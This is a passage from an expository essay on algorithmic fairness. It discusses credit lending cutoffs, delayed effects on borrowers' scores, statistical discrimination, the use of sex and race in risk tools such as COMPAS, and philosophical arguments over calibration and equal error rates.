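Because the total is fixed, every additional low-risk detainee takes the place of someone riskier, who goes free. Parity across the whole sample would mean exchanging about 170 people. The black defendants judges release would benefit, while the white defendants held in their place and the victims of the additional crimes would lose.

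The 9 per cent is a relative increase in crimes by released defendants, so the harm depends on how many such crimes there were to begin with. The estimate also relies on arrests, which overstate the difference in risk, and so the harm from parity, if police watch black neighbourhoods more closely. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime than for minor offences. They also fixed the share of defendants detained at 30 per cent, to match the share whom the commercial score rated as medium or high risk. A county could instead detain fewer people or replace jail with supervision, which would make each mistake less harmful.

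### Whether approved borrowers gain

The lending estimates treat a loan as something good that a lender hands out, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who was refused. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused leaves it unchanged. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, so a borrower whose chance of repaying is p can expect a change of

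75p − 150(1 − p)

The expected change is positive when p is above two-thirds. A group's average change is the sum of these expected changes over everyone approved, divided by the size of the group.

The model gives the following average changes for group B in the worked example. The last column assumes a harsher penalty of 300 points for a default.

| Lowest band approved in B | Share of B approved | Average change, default costs 150 | Average change, default costs 300 |
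|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| 85% (one cutoff) | 40% | +21.0 | +15.0 |
| 70% (parity with A) | 70% | +23.3 | +3.8 |
| 50% | 100% | +12.0 | −30.0 |

As the lender approves more people, B's average score first rises and then falls. With the smaller penalty, lowering B's cutoff to reach parity leaves B slightly better off than a single cutoff does. With the larger penalty, B still gains under parity, but much less than under a single cutoff, and its average score would stop rising at an approval rate of about 73 per cent and decline beyond that.

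Liu and colleagues prove when each outcome occurs. If a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's score on average, then lending for profit alone never lowers any group's average score. This condition is usually plausible, since a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Parity raises the disadvantaged group's average more than lending for profit alone does if it increases lending to that group moderately. It lowers the average if approving the group at the other group's rate would lower its average and the group is a small enough part of the population. Parity moves a small group's cutoff further, so such a group can get more loans than it can repay.

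Equal opportunity can do the same harm, although in many cases it increases lending by less than demographic parity does. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group is so unequal internally that its good borrowers are concentrated at the top and are already approved at a higher rate than the other group's good borrowers. Liu and colleagues found cases in which demographic parity helped and equal opportunity harmed, and the reverse, so neither is safer in general.

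They then ran the model on the 2003 scores, with a population that was 18 per cent black and 82 per cent white. When a default cost the lender four times what a good loan earned, parity lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending had similar effects on that group, and neither lowered its average. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it. Such a lender needs a 91 per cent chance of repayment to break even, so it lends less to everyone, and even with equal approval rates it doesn't lend to the people most likely to default. Whether parity harms borrowers therefore depends on how low a score the lender accepts to achieve it.

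The simulation probably exaggerates the harm, because it uses the default rate on any account, which is 18 per cent at a score of 620, instead of the rate on a new loan, which is about 2 per cent. At that score, the formula gives an expected gain of 34.5 points with the first rate and 70.5 with the second. Someone who would have fallen behind on an old card anyway loses points whether or not the bank grants the new loan. The 75-point gain for repayment and 150-point loss for default are also assumptions, not estimates. A credit score is only part of what matters to a borrower, who may need a car to get to work, or may have to go without other things to repay a loan.

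Liu and colleagues show that parity is more likely to help if the score underestimates the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying, because the lender was then refusing people who would have repaid. In the American credit records described earlier, the measured error is an overestimate. Liu and colleagues would prefer to drop parity and choose the cutoff that raises the group's average score most, within a limit on the lender's losses. In the worked example, with the smaller penalty and a high enough limit on losses, that lender would stop at the 70 per cent band whatever cutoff it used for group A.

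### When borrowers come back

A loan that improves someone's score may also make that person a better customer. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, start from nearly the same model and ask whether a fairer lender might also do better once its borrowers' scores have changed. Their lender weighs both profit and fairness, then decides on the same people again using their new scores.

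In the units of the worked example, a loan to an applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying earns nothing on average. If repaying raises that chance to 85 per cent, the next loan earns 0.25 units on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth an extra 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units, so lending slightly below the old cutoff is profitable. A lender that gives fairness a small weight also lowers B's cutoff.

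Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, if this gain exists at the break-even point, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight ends up worse off than a fairer one, or no better off and less fair. The result holds most easily when fairness means improving the worse-off group's position, because the lender then never reduces anyone's approval rate. If fairness means closing the gap, the lender may also refuse some applicants from the better-off group, who lose their chance to improve. The result then holds only if the gain from the worse-off group exceeds the loss from the better-off group, and the worse-off group does not overtake the better-off one.

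This does not overturn Liu and colleagues' findings. With their numbers, a loan helps borrowers on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds, while the lender breaks even at 80 per cent. Lending a little below 80 per cent can help both sides, but lending far below it, which full parity may require, can harm both.

The theorem also makes fairness look somewhat better than it is, because it compares lenders only after the scores have changed and leaves out their losses on the first round of loans. Those losses are tiny just below the break-even point but grow as the cutoff falls. A lender that expected borrowers to return would lower its cutoff in both groups for its own benefit, even with no concern for fairness. In a competitive market, a borrower whose score has improved may also take the next loan from another bank, and the first lender then gains nothing from the improvement.

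Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender that counts every refused good borrower as a loss can appear to gain when people default, because their scores drop and it becomes easier to refuse them correctly later. A lower loss for the lender is then not evidence that borrowers are better off. In their simulations with the 2003 scores, where the lender counted only the results of loans it made, small weights on fairness again did worse than some larger weight. The lender needed a larger weight when repayment raised scores a lot relative to the damage from default.

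### From 2003 to lending now

Three of these papers use the same 2003 scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The scores describe people with credit records, many of whom were not applying for a loan. The simulated lenders also don't charge riskier borrowers more or vary the size of the loan. The simulated profit losses of 30 per cent under parity and 7 per cent under equal opportunity are therefore not reliable estimates for a bank today.

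The 2003 data are better evidence of how the rules rank by cost. Parity costs more than equal opportunity in these scores because the groups' default rates differ widely, and the recent American records described earlier still show large differences, both overall and among people with the same score. The simulations of later scores show that parity can harm the people it is meant to help, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold, because nobody measured how the additional loans affected the borrowers.

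None of these studies followed a real lender that changed its cutoffs. A lender's ordinary records would not fill the gap, because they show repayment only for people it approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that a bank checking equal opportunity with those people alone will always find a true positive rate of 100 per cent in every group. They propose predicting the missing outcomes and approving some additional applicants to test the predictions. A bank could do this by approving a random selection of applicants just below its cutoff. If it followed both those it approved and those it refused, it would also learn whether the loans helped. Some of the approved applicants would default, and the same experiment for bail would mean choosing at random who goes to jail.

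## Using group membership to make a score more accurate

Most of the group-specific cutoffs discussed so far were corrective. Using group membership to make a score more accurate can instead move the cutoffs against the group that a correction would help.

An attribute improves a prediction only if people with the same score have different chances of the outcome depending on their group, so that at some score s

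P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) ≠ P(Y = 1 | S = s, B)

Adding group membership to a score does not always make it more accurate when base rates differ, because the score may already capture the whole difference, as in the worked example. But real scores contain errors, so group membership usually adds some information about the outcome.

### Kelley's formula

Suppose an applicant's score X is the sum of a true score T and a chance error E, which averages zero and is unrelated to T. The reliability of the score, r, is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people:

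r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

The best straight-line prediction of T from X has the slope Cov(T, X)/Var(X). Because the error is unrelated to T, the covariance is just Var(T), and the slope equals r. The line also passes through the group's mean, m, so

estimate = m + r(X − m) = r·X + (1 − r)·m

This is Kelley's formula, named after the American educational statistician Truman Kelley. Suppose two applicants both score 680, one from group A, which averages 700, and one from group B, which averages 640. With a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives 0.8 × 680 + 0.2 × 700 = 684 for the first and 0.8 × 680 + 0.2 × 640 = 672 for the second. Most members of A have true scores above 680, so a member who scores 680 is more likely to have had bad luck than good. The reverse is true in B, where most true scores are below 680.

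| Reliability | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 690 | 660 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 684 | 672 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 681 | 678 | 3 |
| 1 | 680 | 680 | 0 |

With a reliability of 0.8, a lender that wants an estimate of at least 680 must require a score of 675 from A and 690 from B. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, the lender would approve 65.5 per cent of A and 21.2 per cent of B with a single cutoff of 680. With the separate cutoffs, it would approve 69.1 per cent of A and 15.9 per cent of B, and the gap in approval rates would grow from 44 to 53 percentage points.

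The lender gains little accuracy from using group membership. If the groups are the same size, taking scores at face value gives a typical error (the root mean square) of 22.4 points. Pulling every score towards the common average of 670 reduces the error to 20.7, and pulling each score towards its own group's average instead reduces it to 20.0. Most of the improvement comes from moving scores towards an average at all, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group.

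Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that although the estimates have smaller error, they are biased for individuals. Someone in B with a true score of 680 would average 680 over many measurements, but the formula's estimates would average 672. For someone in A with the same true score, the estimates would average 684. Brennan also notes that a person has as many estimates as they have subgroups. A nurse who is a woman and an immigrant gets one estimate from the average for nurses, another from the average for women and a third from the average for immigrants, and the formula does not determine which to use.

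### Statistical discrimination

The economist Edmund Phelps applied this reasoning to hiring in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). An employer sees a test score but cares about skill, and pays each worker according to their expected skill. If Black applicants are less skilled on average, perhaps because of worse schooling, the employer expects a Black applicant to be less skilled than a white one with the same score. Economists call this statistical discrimination, to distinguish it from discrimination by employers who dislike a group.

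Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated Phelps's model using, in effect, Kelley's formula, and argued that it did not describe economic discrimination. In the model, each group's average pay matches its average productivity, and equal pay for equal test scores would underpay white workers, whom Phelps assumed to be more productive at any given score. But Aigner and Cain also showed that a Black worker in this model earns less on average than a white worker with the same skill, an inequality they called "profoundly disturbing". Both claims are correct because the first compares workers with the same test score and the second compares workers with the same skill.

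The groups can also have the same average skill but take a test that measures one of them less well. Aigner and Cain thought this case more realistic, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. Suppose both groups average 670, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. A score of 720 then gives a skill estimate of 710 in the first group and 695 in the second, while a score of 620 gives 630 and 645. If pay follows these estimates, high scorers in the second group earn less than people with the same score in the first, low scorers earn more, and average pay is the same in both groups.

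The two groups no longer have the same average pay if the employer hires only people with high skill estimates. If true skill has a standard deviation of 45 points, an employer that requires an estimate of at least 700 hires 23 per cent of the well-measured group and 17 per cent of the other, although both groups are equally skilled.

Aigner and Cain added that employers may also dislike uncertainty and pay less to workers whose skill is harder to judge. They doubted that this explained much. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 per cent less than white workers with the same schooling, which seemed too much for a risk discount. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, and employers who mind risk less would bid the wages up. Unequal reliability would also predict that low-scoring Black workers earn more than low-scoring white workers, but Aigner and Cain knew of no data showing this.

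These models assume that employers know the true group averages. Aigner and Cain argued that competition would drive out employers who got them wrong, but they offered no direct evidence that it does.

A correct belief about a group can also create the difference it describes. Patty and Penn, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, discuss models in which two groups start out identical and behave differently only because of what people believe about each other. Suppose employers expect fewer women to be qualified and demand a higher test score from them. Training is then less likely to get a woman hired, so fewer women train, and the employers turn out to be right. Sex now predicts skill, and an employer that checks its records will find no error in its belief.

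### Sex and reoffending

The best-known argument for using group membership to predict risk concerns women with criminal records. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp of 14,310 federal offenders. They tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which probation officers use to decide who needs the most intensive services. The tool does not consider sex. Among people who scored 10 to 12, which the tool labels "moderate", 37 per cent of women and 52 per cent of men reoffended. At the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested again for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

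If 85 of every 100 people with a moderate score were men, a sex-blind estimate would put everyone's risk at about 50 per cent. That would be 2 points too low for men and 13 points too high for women. The error is larger for women because there are fewer of them, so they have less influence on the average.

Skeem and colleagues recommend interpreting the scores separately for women and men. Adding race, by contrast, would have improved the predictions little in an earlier study of more than 34,000 offenders, because a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white people. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, however. If the police are less likely to arrest a woman for the same conduct, the true difference between the sexes is smaller than the difference in arrests.

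The result also depends on the tool and on what it predicts. In *Where's the bias*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of bias by sex in the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky courts use before trial. Men and women there missed court dates at equal rates.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted accuracy as a reason to use sex in a risk score. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that takes sex into account. Both sides appeared to agree that men reoffend more often than women. The court reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and it held that using the score had not violated Loomis's right to due process.

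The ruling is fairly narrow. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, and the court found no proof that the judge had relied on sex. It said that a COMPAS score could not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and it required a warning to judges that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The court therefore accepted, without local evidence, that using sex made the scores more accurate.

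The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, because its maker kept the method secret. Loomis said the tool treated sex as a risk factor. The State said the tool assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with a reference group of their own sex. If that comparison produces a ranking, it works like the within-group percentiles described earlier and gives women and men the same share of high scores whatever their actual risks. That would be closer to corrective use, and would make women look as risky as men unless the judge also knew the reoffending rate for each sex.

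### Race and credit records

In credit, using race to improve predictions would mostly hurt Black borrowers, who fall behind on payments more often than others with the same score. In the Federal Reserve's 2007 study, Asian borrowers and recent immigrants repaid better than their scores implied. The immigrants had short credit histories, like young people, who default more often, so the scoring model gave them lower scores than their repayment justified. A lender that considered recent immigration would have raised its estimates of how likely they were to repay.

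Kelley's formula predicts that a noisy score will overrate a group with a lower average, and credit scores do overrate Black borrowers. But credit records also leave out savings and job security, which affect repayment, so this pattern does not prove that noise is the cause.

Separate evidence indicates that the scores are noisier for minorities. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, report that modern credit scores are closer to random for racial and ethnic minorities than for the majority, mainly because minority borrowers have shorter or thinner credit histories. They draw on *How Costly Is Noise?* (2022) by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who traced the noise to the credit records and found that leaving race out of the scoring model was not the main problem. Even a lender who knows a borrower's race has difficulty telling a good borrower with a thin file from a bad one.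 Caro and Nelson also point out that the noise can perpetuate itself by adding to the noise in the data lenders use to build later models.

### Race in disease-risk prediction

Doctors also have to decide whether to use group membership when they estimate a patient's risk of disease. Unlike in lending, a higher risk estimate usually benefits the person, because it can lead to a test or treatment. Asian Americans tend to develop diabetes at a lower body weight than white Americans, so a model based only on age and weight understates their risk, and some of them miss a test they should have had.

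*Reevaluating the role of race and ethnicity in diabetes screening* (2023), by Madison Coots and colleagues, found that adding race and ethnicity made estimates of diabetes risk substantially more accurate, but that the great majority of patients received the same screening recommendation either way. In later work on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, the same researchers found that at least 95 per cent of patients would receive the same decision with or without race in the model.

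The few decisions that change also make little difference, because they concern people close to the cutoff. In the lending example, a loan earns 5 × (p − 0.8) units on average, where p is the probability of repayment. If a group-blind score gives an applicant an 82 per cent chance of repaying and a group-aware score corrects it to 78 per cent, refusing the loan saves the lender only 0.1 units on average. A loan to someone with a 50 per cent chance would lose 1.5 units. Similarly, in screening, the benefits of a test only slightly outweigh its drawbacks for a patient whose risk is just above the cutoff.

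This reasoning depends on the cutoff being the point at which a test or loan stops being worthwhile. If a hospital has only enough places for its highest-risk patients, the cutoff is higher, and a patient just below it may lose a great deal by being turned away. Coots and colleagues therefore expect race to be more useful when doctors have to ration treatment. A benefit that is small on average across the whole population may also be concentrated in one group.

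### When the attribute widens the gap

An attribute can carry real information and still make a model worse near the cutoff. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, show how this happens in logistic regression, one of the commonest methods for building scores. The method adds up a person's characteristics, each with its own weight, and converts the total z into a probability:

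p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the model includes sex as a yes-or-no variable, it shifts z by the same amount for every woman. The effect on the probability depends on how high it was to begin with. A shift of 0.75 raises a probability of 90 per cent to 95 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 68 per cent. A weight chosen to fit the whole population can therefore have its largest effect on people near a cutoff of 50 per cent, even if the sexes differ less there than elsewhere.

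Höltgen and Oliver illustrated this with census data from New York, using education and sex to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The model that included sex classified men as high earners if they had a two-year associate's degree, but women only if they had a master's degree. Near the cutoff, it overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's. A model that used education alone was correct almost as often, 69.9 per cent of the time compared with 70.0 per cent for the model that included sex, and left a much smaller gap between the sexes.

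They then compared models with and without a sensitive attribute on two American census datasets and one of Swiss job seekers. Leaving out sex, race or citizenship reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent, and sometimes increased it. It also narrowed the gap between groups in favourable predictions by 15 to 80 per cent. The effect appeared both in logistic regression and in models built from decision trees.

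Höltgen and Oliver used the Swiss data to imitate a disputed system that Austria's employment service designed to decide which job seekers should receive training. The Austrian model lowered the estimated chances of finding work for women, and further for women with care duties. It classed 5 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men as too unlikely to find work for training to be worthwhile. Its defenders replied that it reflected real chances in the labour market. When Höltgen and Oliver's decision-tree version included sex as an input, it excluded 8.3 per cent of women and 3.9 per cent of men from training. Without that input, it excluded 6.1 per cent of women and 4.5 per cent of men, and ranked people by risk almost as well.

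In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) ran statistical tests of fairness on credit models, using a database of retail borrowers. Models that used gender failed. Most models without it passed, but some highly flexible ones still failed.

Sensitive attributes may still be useful despite these results. Höltgen and Oliver mostly counted correct classifications at a cutoff of 50 per cent, and that count can stay the same while the estimated probabilities become less accurate for one group. A modeller could also let the effect of sex vary with education instead of keeping it fixed. But the results undermine the Austrian defence, because several models can fit the same data about equally well and treat women quite differently.

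### Accuracy and better data

Accuracy is a reason to use an attribute if outcomes differ between groups at the same score and the difference changes decisions that matter. By that standard, there is a fairly good case for considering sex in the federal risk tool, but a weak one for considering race. The case for race is also weak in the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues built for Broward County, where adding it did not improve the predictions. Any comparison should also include the best model without the attribute, since a poor one makes the attribute look more useful than it is.

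The argument from accuracy applies equally whether or not a group is disadvantaged. Someone who supports lower risk scores for women solely because this makes the scores more accurate would also have to support higher cutoffs for Black borrowers, given the same kind of evidence. Anyone who accepts one and rejects the other needs a further reason, such as a moral objection to judging individuals by group statistics or a legal ban on using the attribute.

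Better information about individuals avoids much of this conflict. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, two applicants with the same score but from different groups get estimates 12 points apart. Raising the reliability to 0.95 reduces the difference to 3. It also raises the average estimate for the person in B whose true score is 680 from 672 to 678. A group-specific cutoff can't help that person without equally helping everyone else in B with the same score. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approval rates.

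The other half would remain, because more precise scores do not change how often people repay. Some borrowers would also be worse off, because noisy scores had overrated them. Lenders could add records of rent, phone and electricity payments to thin credit files, but unpaid phone and utility bills were among the most common sources of delinquency in the recent American records. Adding these payments would help applicants who pay on time, but it would also reveal missed payments by others.

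## Whether one cutoff for everyone is the fair rule

Better data would narrow the gap in approval rates but not close it, so a lender still has to choose between one cutoff and several. The usual case for a single cutoff has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fairness requires treating people alike when the evidence about them is alike.
2. If a score is calibrated within groups, the same score is the same evidence about everyone, whatever their group.
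3. So a decision-maker who applies one cutoff to a calibrated score treats people fairly, and the unequal approval rates that result are not in themselves unfair.

The argument for one cutoff is most persuasive from the refused applicant's point of view. If the lender in the worked example lowers only group B's cutoff, it refuses a member of A with a 70 per cent chance of repaying and lends to a member of B with the same chance, and the only reason it can give the first applicant is their group.

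### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the literature on this argument grew out of a dispute about predicting crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial risk tool in the *Loomis* case, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 and does not use race. ProPublica counted defendants in Broward County, Florida, as "high risk" if they scored 5 or above, and checked who was arrested again within two years. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the figures.

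| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 51% | 39% |
| "High risk" among those with no new arrest | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| "Low risk" among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers pointed out that about the same share of Black and white defendants at each score had a new arrest. Both claims were arithmetically correct, and so was the finding that Black defendants with no new arrest had received the high-risk label 1.9 times as often as white defendants with no new arrest.

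### Calibration against equal error rates

Some algebra shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a share p of a group will have a new arrest. If the tool labels a share TPR of these people high risk, its correct high-risk labels cover p × TPR of the group. Its wrong ones cover (1 − p) × FPR. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of high-risk labels that prove right. The ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is then

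(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose that, in each group, COMPAS had rated 60 per cent of the defendants who were later arrested as high risk, and 60 per cent of its high-risk ratings had been correct. With Broward County's base rates, the false positive rates would have been 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The real gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS rated 72 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested as high risk, but only 52 per cent of the white defendants who were. A single cutoff tends to produce this difference in TPR when one group's scores are higher.

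In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation to prove that if base rates differ between groups and a tool predicts imperfectly, the groups cannot have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses) all at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had already proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

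The core of that result takes only a few lines. Let x be a group's average score among people who have the outcome, and y its average among people who do not. The average for the whole group is px + (1 − p)y. With a calibrated score this average equals p, so

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

Suppose a score is calibrated in two groups, and the average score of people who would repay is the same in both, as is the average score of people who would default. The two groups must then have the same repayment rate, unless the score is perfect and gives 100 per cent to everyone who would repay and 0 to everyone who would default. In the lending example, people who would repay have an average score of 85 per cent in group A and 76 per cent in group B, and people who would default average 71 and 62 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all these conditions only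 if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Equal error rates are a little easier to achieve for decisions than for scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the exact conditions under which calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at a single cutoff. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group would repay and 40 of 100 in another. In each group the lender approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. In the first group, 86 per cent of those approved and 27 per cent of those refused would repay. In the second, the figures are 73 and 14 per cent. A score that gives each person the matching percentage is calibrated, and a cutoff of 50 per cent for both groups produces equal error rates.

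Long's statement that the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate is therefore too strong. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* examines the conditions under which calibrated scores guarantee unequal error rates. A lender cannot count on its data fitting the exception, and forcing the scores to fit it is wasteful. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a calibrated score can in general satisfy only one error-rate constraint, such as equal false negative rates. Even then, the score does no better than an existing score with a share of its predictions replaced at random.

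### Coins and rooms

If fairness required satisfying all these measures at once, fair prediction would be impossible for most real groups. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

Hedden imagines giving each person a coin at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, from 0 to 1. The people go at random into room A or room B. Someone then has to predict whose coin will land heads. The best method is to use the label as the score and predict heads if it is above one half. Suppose the rooms turn out as follows, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

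| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that prove right | 75% | 60% |

The predictions for the people in room B are worse on every measure of error because their coins are closer to even and so harder to predict, but nobody has treated them unfairly. The method violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, including demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive value. The base rates in the two rooms are equal, so unequal base rates are not the only cause of such violations. The method does satisfy calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 60 per cent has the same chance of landing heads in either room.

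Hedden has a simpler argument against demographic parity. A lender who could foresee every repayment would approve 82.5 per cent of group A and 72 per cent of group B, and so would violate parity without misjudging any applicant.

The thought experiment shows that a fair method can violate these criteria, but not that every method that violates them is fair. Hedden acknowledges that rooms differ from races, because a room has no history of oppression and does not affect anybody's coin. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The coin example cannot settle whether a violation that is harmless between rooms would be unfair between races.

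Hedden asks whether the prediction is fair and treats what people do with it as a separate matter, so the argument doesn't establish that a single cutoff is fair either. One remedy Hedden mentions for an unjust outcome is to keep the score and use different cutoffs for different groups.

Calibration can require a score to take group membership into account. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30 per cent chance. The only calibrated score then depends on the room. Hedden would prefer more information but, if none is available, is inclined to give up group-blindness rather than calibration. Applying the same preference to American credit data, where scores overrate Black borrowers, would mean lowering Black applicants' scores.

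### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva proposed a different criterion, base rate tracking, in 2022, and restates and defends it in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024). It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The rationale is that an algorithm should treat groups differently only as far as they really differ. Scores must neither exaggerate the difference between the groups nor understate it. For example, Eva thinks it would be plainly unfair to predict that women reoffend about as often as men if women actually reoffend much less often.

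A calibrated score always meets this standard, since its average in each group equals the base rate, but a score can also meet it without being calibrated. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two of three Asian people and one of three Hispanic people will reoffend, and an algorithm gives every Asian person a score of 5/6 and every Hispanic person 1/2. Each score is 1/6 above the group's base rate, so the algorithm tracks the base rates without being calibrated. Eva also allows a version of the standard that compares ratios instead of differences. The algorithm fails that version, because the Asian average is 1.25 times the base rate and the Hispanic average is 1.5 times.

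Weakening calibration in this way does not remove the conflict with equal error rates. Stewart and colleagues prove that, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, no score can satisfy either version and also have equal averages across groups, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. Nielsen and Stewart's *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024) describes another weakened form, called Spanning, that avoids the conflict.

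COMPAS passes the looser test of calibration. *Reevaluating COMPAS* measures its departures from base rate tracking, Eva's test, in four ways and finds that it fails. Whether that makes it unfair depends on Eva's intuition, and the second half of that intuition is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bag is scanned although some passengers pose more risk than others. Many people would regard extra checks for the riskier passengers as the unfair policy. Base rate tracking also concerns only averages, so a lender who gives every applicant their group's base rate as a score satisfies it exactly.

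### Which groups, and how much evidence

The second premise leaves open which groups the score must be calibrated for. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this omission undermines the premise. In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8, and the eight groups below are the same size. The table gives the share of each group that has the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
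|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the rate among people who score 8 is 80 per cent for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds alike. It is not calibrated by sex, because the rate is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80 per cent judged by her race alone, 67.5 per cent judged by her sex alone, and 70 per cent judged by her race, sex and age together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race doesn't solve it, so it cannot guarantee that an 8 is the same evidence about Emily as about a Black man of 35.

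Calibrating the score for more groups helps, but only a perfect score is calibrated for every possible group, because any other score is miscalibrated for the group made up of the people it gets wrong. The federal probation tool described earlier is a real example of Hu's pattern. Its scores meant about the same for Black and white offenders but not for women and men, so a single cutoff on that tool meets the argument's test for race but not for sex.

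Eva responds by requiring fairness only between groups that matter socially or historically, such as those defined by age, race or sex. In one of Eva's examples, an insurer's algorithm overstates the risk of older drivers relative to younger ones when both have good credit, and understates it when both have bad credit. Eva concludes that the algorithm is not unfair to older drivers, because the errors offset each other. Hu replies that the offset is little comfort to an older driver with good credit, who gets a worse score than the evidence supports so that someone else can get a better one.

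Hu's objection defeats the claim that calibration determines what a score means for an individual, but it is weaker against using calibration as a check. If the predicted outcome occurs for 80 per cent of people with a given score in one race and 60 per cent in another, whoever uses the score has good reason to correct it, and Hu leaves open that calibration may be useful for finding such problems. The second premise then becomes the more modest claim that the same score is the same evidence on average, for the groups that somebody has checked.

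A calibrated score can also be poor at separating safe applicants from risky ones. When the lender scored everyone by their group's base rate, it refused the 200 safest applicants in group B. They could object under the first premise, because the lender ignored evidence about them that was just like the evidence about the best applicants in A.

David Grant calls a related problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the characteristics that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood has trouble proving their reliability. Long also accepts that a calibrated score can be unfair if it exposes people to more errors than necessary. The argument for one cutoff therefore also requires that the score make reasonable use of the evidence the lender has or could get. This may be the hardest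 premise to satisfy when credit files are thin.

### Equal risk and unequal harm

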